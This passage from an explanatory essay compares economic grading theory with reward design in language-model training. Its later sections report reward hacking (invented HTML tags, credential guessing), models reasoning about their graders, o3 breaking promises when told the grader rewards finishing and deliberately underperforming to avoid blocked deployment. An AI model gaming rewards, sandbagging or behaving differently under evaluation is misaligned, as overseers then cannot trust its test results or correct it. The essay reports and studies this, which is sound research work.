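| Levelling-off formula | 70.8% |

Limiting scores around the running average probably failed because the limit rises as the average does. The large differences in the table also depend on when training stopped. The policy trained on raw scores improved before it collapsed, and the levelling-off formula only slightly raised the best win rate reached during training. The formula mainly helped by keeping the policy good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

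The formula also prevented a collapse in larger Gemma and Llama models. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. The formula helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because it mainly helps the second model that predicts rewards, which GRPO lacks. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also undo the levelling off. For example, four outputs that score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference earn rewards between 0.98 and 1.00, but their advantages range from −1.64 to +0.91.

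A scale with few levels does not prevent this kind of gaming either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics, using a judge that was given the correct answer and scored each output from 1 to 5. The 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, while its accuracy fell. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after. Its final accuracy was 55.5% with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and 67.8% with the researchers' own method, which discourages updates that depend on sharp peaks in the reward.

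### Fine rewards and length penalties

Fine rewards are also easier to disturb when a developer adds a second goal. Training on open-ended tasks tends to make answers longer, so developers often adjust the reward to favour shorter ones. Suppose four outputs earn 0.800, 0.780, 0.755 and 0.705 for quality. If the second loses 0.04 for being too long, it falls to 0.740 and ranks below the third.

| Quality reward | Reward after the penalty | Difference from the average before | Difference from the average after |
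|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.800 | +0.040 | +0.050 |
| 0.780 | 0.740 | +0.020 | −0.010 |
| 0.755 | 0.755 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0.705 | 0.705 | −0.055 | −0.045 |

The penalty makes the second output less likely, although its quality is above average. It also lowers the average reward, which makes the third output more likely even though its quality and reward haven't changed. If the top two outputs had earned 1 and the others 0, a penalty of 0.04 would not have changed which outputs became more likely and which less.

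*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with an existing length-control method. The paper applied the method to stored groups of outputs, first with the original fine rewards and then with the same rewards reduced to two levels in four ways.

| Source of the quality reward | Signs reversed with fine rewards | Signs reversed with two levels |
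|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Judge with a rubric | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge without a rubric | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Both cases used the same outputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of granularity on these reversals. It does not show how well a policy would learn from two-level rewards with a length penalty.

A separate training experiment with Qwen3-4B shows that the reversals do some harm. The existing method made answers about a third shorter but kept only 75.5% of the quality gained from training without length control. When the researchers ignored every output whose advantage had changed sign, the policy kept 86.8% of that gain and its answers were about as short.

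Their own method kept all of the gain at the same length. It calculates advantages from quality alone, then gives a bonus only to shorter outputs with a positive advantage. The bonus is larger when the good outputs are close in quality. With a bonus of fixed strength, no advantage changed sign, but the policy kept only 82% of the gain. A developer can therefore use fine rewards and still control length by adding the length bonus after calculating the advantages.

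### What developers disclose

Several developers now use criteria like these in training. Shan and Shao find them in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek describes training data with rubrics and a reward model that writes out its assessment. For chat and role-play data, the GLM-5 report lists criteria including instruction following, expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long conversations. According to its report on Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA adds a length adjustment to the quality reward before calculating advantages, the order that Weng and colleagues advise against.

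Shan and Shao say these practices are only partially documented, so outsiders have little basis for comparing how many levels developers give each verdict or how they combine verdicts into a reward.

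## Which findings about people carry over to AI training

A finding about students or salespeople applies to AI training only if the training meets the finding's assumptions. The table compares the main assumptions with training under GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments above.

| Assumption about people | Nearest counterpart in training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learners care about rank | GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt | Holds in part |
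| One learner's luck is separate from another's, so absolute grading beats a curve | All outputs to a prompt share its difficulty | Fails |
| Learners differ in ability | Prompts differ in difficulty for one policy | Holds in part |
| Learners choose their effort knowing the grading scheme | Rewards for sampled outputs change the policy | Fails, except perhaps for models that reason about their graders |
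| Candidates can refuse to be graded | The evaluator grades every sampled output | Fails |
| Learners dislike risk and feel stress | None established | Fails |
| People game a grade when the gain exceeds the cost | Training reinforces gaming that happens by chance, often at no cost | Holds in part |

### Rank, and the case against curves

Dubey and Geanakoplos assume that students want to outrank their classmates. Some students may not, but GRPO makes rewards relative for any policy. It compares only outputs from the same policy to the same prompt, so the comparison is narrower than a class ranking. Unlike a ranking, it also takes into account the gaps between scores. If three outputs score 9, 8 and 1, the second ranks in the middle but still gets an advantage of +0.56.

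Exact scores fail to motivate the strong student in their model because that student will come first anyway. No output in a GRPO group has such a guaranteed lead. Their case of students with equal ability is a closer match. There, coarse grades help only by hiding differences that don't reflect effort. The same reasoning supports coarse rewards in training when the judge is noisy.

The proof that absolute grading beats a curve requires students' scores to be independent. In AI training, a hard prompt lowers the scores of all its outputs together, and a curve corrects for this kind of shared bad luck. If a policy passes seven of eight attempts at an easy prompt and one of eight at a hard one, every pass counts as +0.5 against a fixed standard of 0.5. Against the group average, which acts as a curve, a pass counts as +0.125 on the easy prompt and +0.875 on the hard one. Before GRPO divides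 by the standard deviation, both standards push the policy in the same direction on average, usually with less noise when the standard is the group average. So although a curve can remove a student's reason to work, here it mostly changes how many samples training needs.

The remaining objection to grading on a curve is that the best output in a bad group gets a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues propose a minimum baseline, which applies an absolute standard when a group does badly and a curve when it does well. They also favor it because the average reward of 4 to 16 outputs is only an estimate of the policy's expected reward, and about half the time it is too low, which inflates every advantage in the group. But a single standard cannot suit every prompt, so they suggest considering the average reward on medium-difficulty tasks when choosing it. Their accuracy results were mixed, so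 they don't show that absolute grading generally trains a better policy.

### Easy and hard prompts in place of strong and weak students

Training usually involves one policy rather than a class of students, so the variation comes from how difficult each prompt is for that policy. In the earlier illustration, idle students scored 70–90 if strong and 40–60 if weak, and work added ten points. Suppose a policy's outputs score 70–90 on an easy prompt and 40–60 on a hard one, again with all scores in each range equally likely.

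| Grades | Students who gain from working | Easy prompt: groups of 8 that tie | Hard prompt: groups of 8 that tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Pass mark of 65 | Weak student only | 100% | 100% |
| Cut-offs at 50 and 85 | Both | 10% | 0.8% |

Exact scores don't motivate either student, but they do distinguish between the outputs to each prompt. A pass mark of 65 motivates the weak student to work, because doing so brings a 25% chance of passing. The policy learns nothing from this pass mark, because every output to the easy prompt passes and every output to the hard one fails.

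The advice to put cut-offs within reach therefore carries over, and prompts that vary widely in difficulty may need several cut-offs. A developer can also set a different pass mark for each prompt, which a school would find hard to defend. This works because outputs to a hard prompt never compete with outputs to an easy one. That is also why the result that A's should be scarce does not carry over, since it depends on weak students having a chance to catch strong ones.

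Goel's formulas for the best grades in a contest also don't apply to AI training, because a policy doesn't weigh prizes against effort. In Goel's model, a larger middle prize makes strong students decide that first place isn't worth the extra work. Partial credit can also leave a policy stuck on mediocre outputs, as Shang and colleagues showed, but only because those outputs are more common.

Prompts affect one another through the policy's shared parameters, so training on easy problems may raise or lower the pass rate on hard ones. The contest models have no equivalent, since in them one student's work does not change another's ability.

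### Grades that the policy has never earned

A student can work for an A without ever having had one, but a policy learns from the rewards for outputs it has sampled, so an A that none of those outputs earns has no effect. Sampling is only part of the reason. Shang and colleagues prove that even if training could take every possible output into account, changing the rewards of very improbable outputs would barely change the policy over a fixed period of training. The longer the training, the more improbable those outputs have to be for the guarantee to hold.

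Adding a top grade that none of the policy's current outputs would earn should therefore have no effect at first. It starts to matter if training on other rewards or other prompts leads the policy to produce outputs that earn it. An ambitious student, by contrast, might respond as soon as the school announces the new grade.

The effort people make near a cut-off has a closer parallel in AI training. The economics students in Oettinger's study did better near a cut-off, and a policy trained with pass/fail rewards learns most from prompts that it passes about half the time. The policy's pattern follows from the advantage formula, though, and doesn't require any motive.

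### Refusal, risk and discouragement

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's case for coarse certificates depends on some sellers preferring not to apply. It does not carry over to training, where the evaluator grades every sampled output. An AI model can answer "I don't know", but the developer sets the reward for that answer too, whereas what a seller without a certificate gets depends on what buyers infer from its absence. Economic models in which a grade's value depends on what employers infer from it, including Goel's, do not carry over for a similar reason, since the training algorithm uses the number itself.

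Holmström's argument for detailed performance measures assumes that employees dislike risk and need compensation for bearing noise in their evaluations. Standard AI training raises the average reward, so a certain 0.5 counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 1. Informative measures are still useful because they reduce noise, so training needs fewer samples.

The formula that Micha and colleagues use for discouragement resembles the advantage in reinforcement learning, since both subtract an expected grade or reward from the actual one, but their effects are nearly opposite. A disappointing grade lowers the student's ability in their model, whereas a below-average reward in training makes that particular output less likely, which is one way a policy improves.

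Stress has no established counterpart either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model expressed distress slightly less often during this stage of training than other recent models did. Even if such expressions reflect something like stress, that comparison gives no reason to think a coarser scale would reduce it.

### Gaming without knowing the cut-off

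Students taking New York's Regents exams could hardly aim for exactly 65 without the chart that markers used to convert scores, but a policy can learn to game its evaluator without knowing the scoring rules. If a few outputs happen to game the evaluator and earn more reward, training makes them more common. For example, the models trained by Egashira and colleagues learned to write "python".

Such habits can spread. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that related reward hacking then appeared in environments held out of training. The company removed the affected environments from future runs.

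The economic models do less well at predicting where gaming stops, and the argument that fine scores keep gaming small does not carry over to AI training. In the earlier illustration, students inflated exact scores by no more than half a point because gaming took effort. A policy faces no such limit unless the developer adds one, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without a limit, inflation can continue as long as it raises the score. A pass mark at least stops rewarding inflation once an output has passed.

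A policy that discovers exploits by chance is limited because training can reinforce an exploit only after it appears in some output. A model that works out how its grader operates could try an exploit on purpose.

### Models that reason about their graders

Some models reason about how they will be graded. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning used to train the company's o3 model, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of outputs mentioning that the model's alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. Broader reasoning about rewards, graders and oversight also became more common on difficult engineering tasks. In one environment where they checked, this increase occurred without the reasoning getting longer.

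The model often guessed at details, such as whether hidden tests would catch a workaround or whether a language model would do the scoring. Its guesses could be wrong. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a commentary on this work, gives a more sceptical interpretation of the published transcripts.

Reasoning about a grader does not necessarily change what a model does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect on behaviour by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The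 table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3, before safety training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The documents set the grader against the leadership. If they had described only the grader, a model might have followed its preference because it assumed the leadership shared it. The late version already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the notable change is that it rarely did so after reading that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues also found a growing tendency to follow the grader on neutral coding style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. They limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested.

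*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a hint about the reward contradicts an instruction about which number to output. A late version of o3 followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model did. It sometimes did so even after being warned that people would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff. Commenters disagree about whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

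Models may also represent a grader without mentioning it. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some coding environments, the descriptions often referred to a grader when the model's text did not. Most suggested only that the model assumed it would be graded, but some suggested that it was choosing actions to satisfy the grader. Both kinds of description became more common during training, mainly in environments where Anthropic considered the grader easy to exploit.

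Suppressing these internal signals mainly changed the model's superficial habits of style and presentation. The researchers studied a different version of the model from the one released, and the tool can invent content, although a second method broadly agreed with its results. A Claude model also judged the descriptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to a similar arrangement in an earlier system card because evaluators from the same family may share the model's assumptions.

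Explicit remarks are rare in other settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 outputs from each of six open-weight models on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated, and at most 0.2% showed clear signs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies from ordinary use. These figures exclude any reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

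### What changes if a model anticipates its grade

A model that acts on what it expects a grader to reward is closer to the student in an economic model. It can aim for a grade it has never received, or do just enough to pass. There is a hint of this in one of OpenAI's tests, where the model learned from its prompt that scoring above a stated threshold would block its deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for the version from late in the earlier training. The incentive was deployment rather than a training reward, but the model was responding to a cut-off in advance.

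What the developer discloses about the grading scheme would matter for such a model, as it does for students. A random pass mark, like the one in Perez-Richet and Skreta's emissions test, might discourage the model from deliberately aiming for a bare pass, whereas an ordinary policy would respond only to the average reward. The economic models would fit imperfectly, because they assume that people know the scheme and have stable aims. These AI models guess at the scheme, and researchers cannot yet tell what their ultimate aims are. The experiments varied the description of the grader's preferences but not the number of reward levels, so they don't show whether coarse or fine rewards encourage this reasoning.

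### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply contract theory directly to AI by comparing a reward function to an employment contract that cannot cover every situation. People leave gaps in contracts because they fail to foresee something, because drafting is expensive, or because a court could not verify what happened, and designers leave gaps in rewards for similar reasons. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) uses the same analogy.

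Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this finding, the most relevant of those they borrow, to AI. They suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if it is also to learn to accommodate other drivers, which is harder to reward.

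This offers a possible reason for coarse rewards unrelated to noise. If the car gets a pass for arriving on time, it earns no extra reward for saving another minute. The pharmaceutical salespeople similarly visited more doctors once they had reached the quota for their bonus. But a salesperson with free time may have other reasons to do useful work, whereas a policy whose outputs all pass gets no update. The car will therefore not become more courteous to other drivers unless something else rewards courtesy.

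Weakening an incentive is also harder in GRPO than in a contract. A company can halve a salesperson's gain from each sale by halving the commission, but halving every reward in GRPO leaves the advantages unchanged. A developer can reduce the weight on speed only relative to another part of the reward, so they need some measure of the other goal, even a poor one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise two objections themselves. The first is that employees arrive with their own interests, while an AI system's goal comes from its designer. The second is that machines do not bargain over their rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer the first by saying that a conflict arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. This answer assumes that the system pursues its reward, which describes the late version of o3 better than it describes a policy that has only become more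 likely to repeat what worked.

People cope with incomplete contracts better than machines do because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker paid by the box will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase, even if its box-moving is scored on a thousand-level scale.
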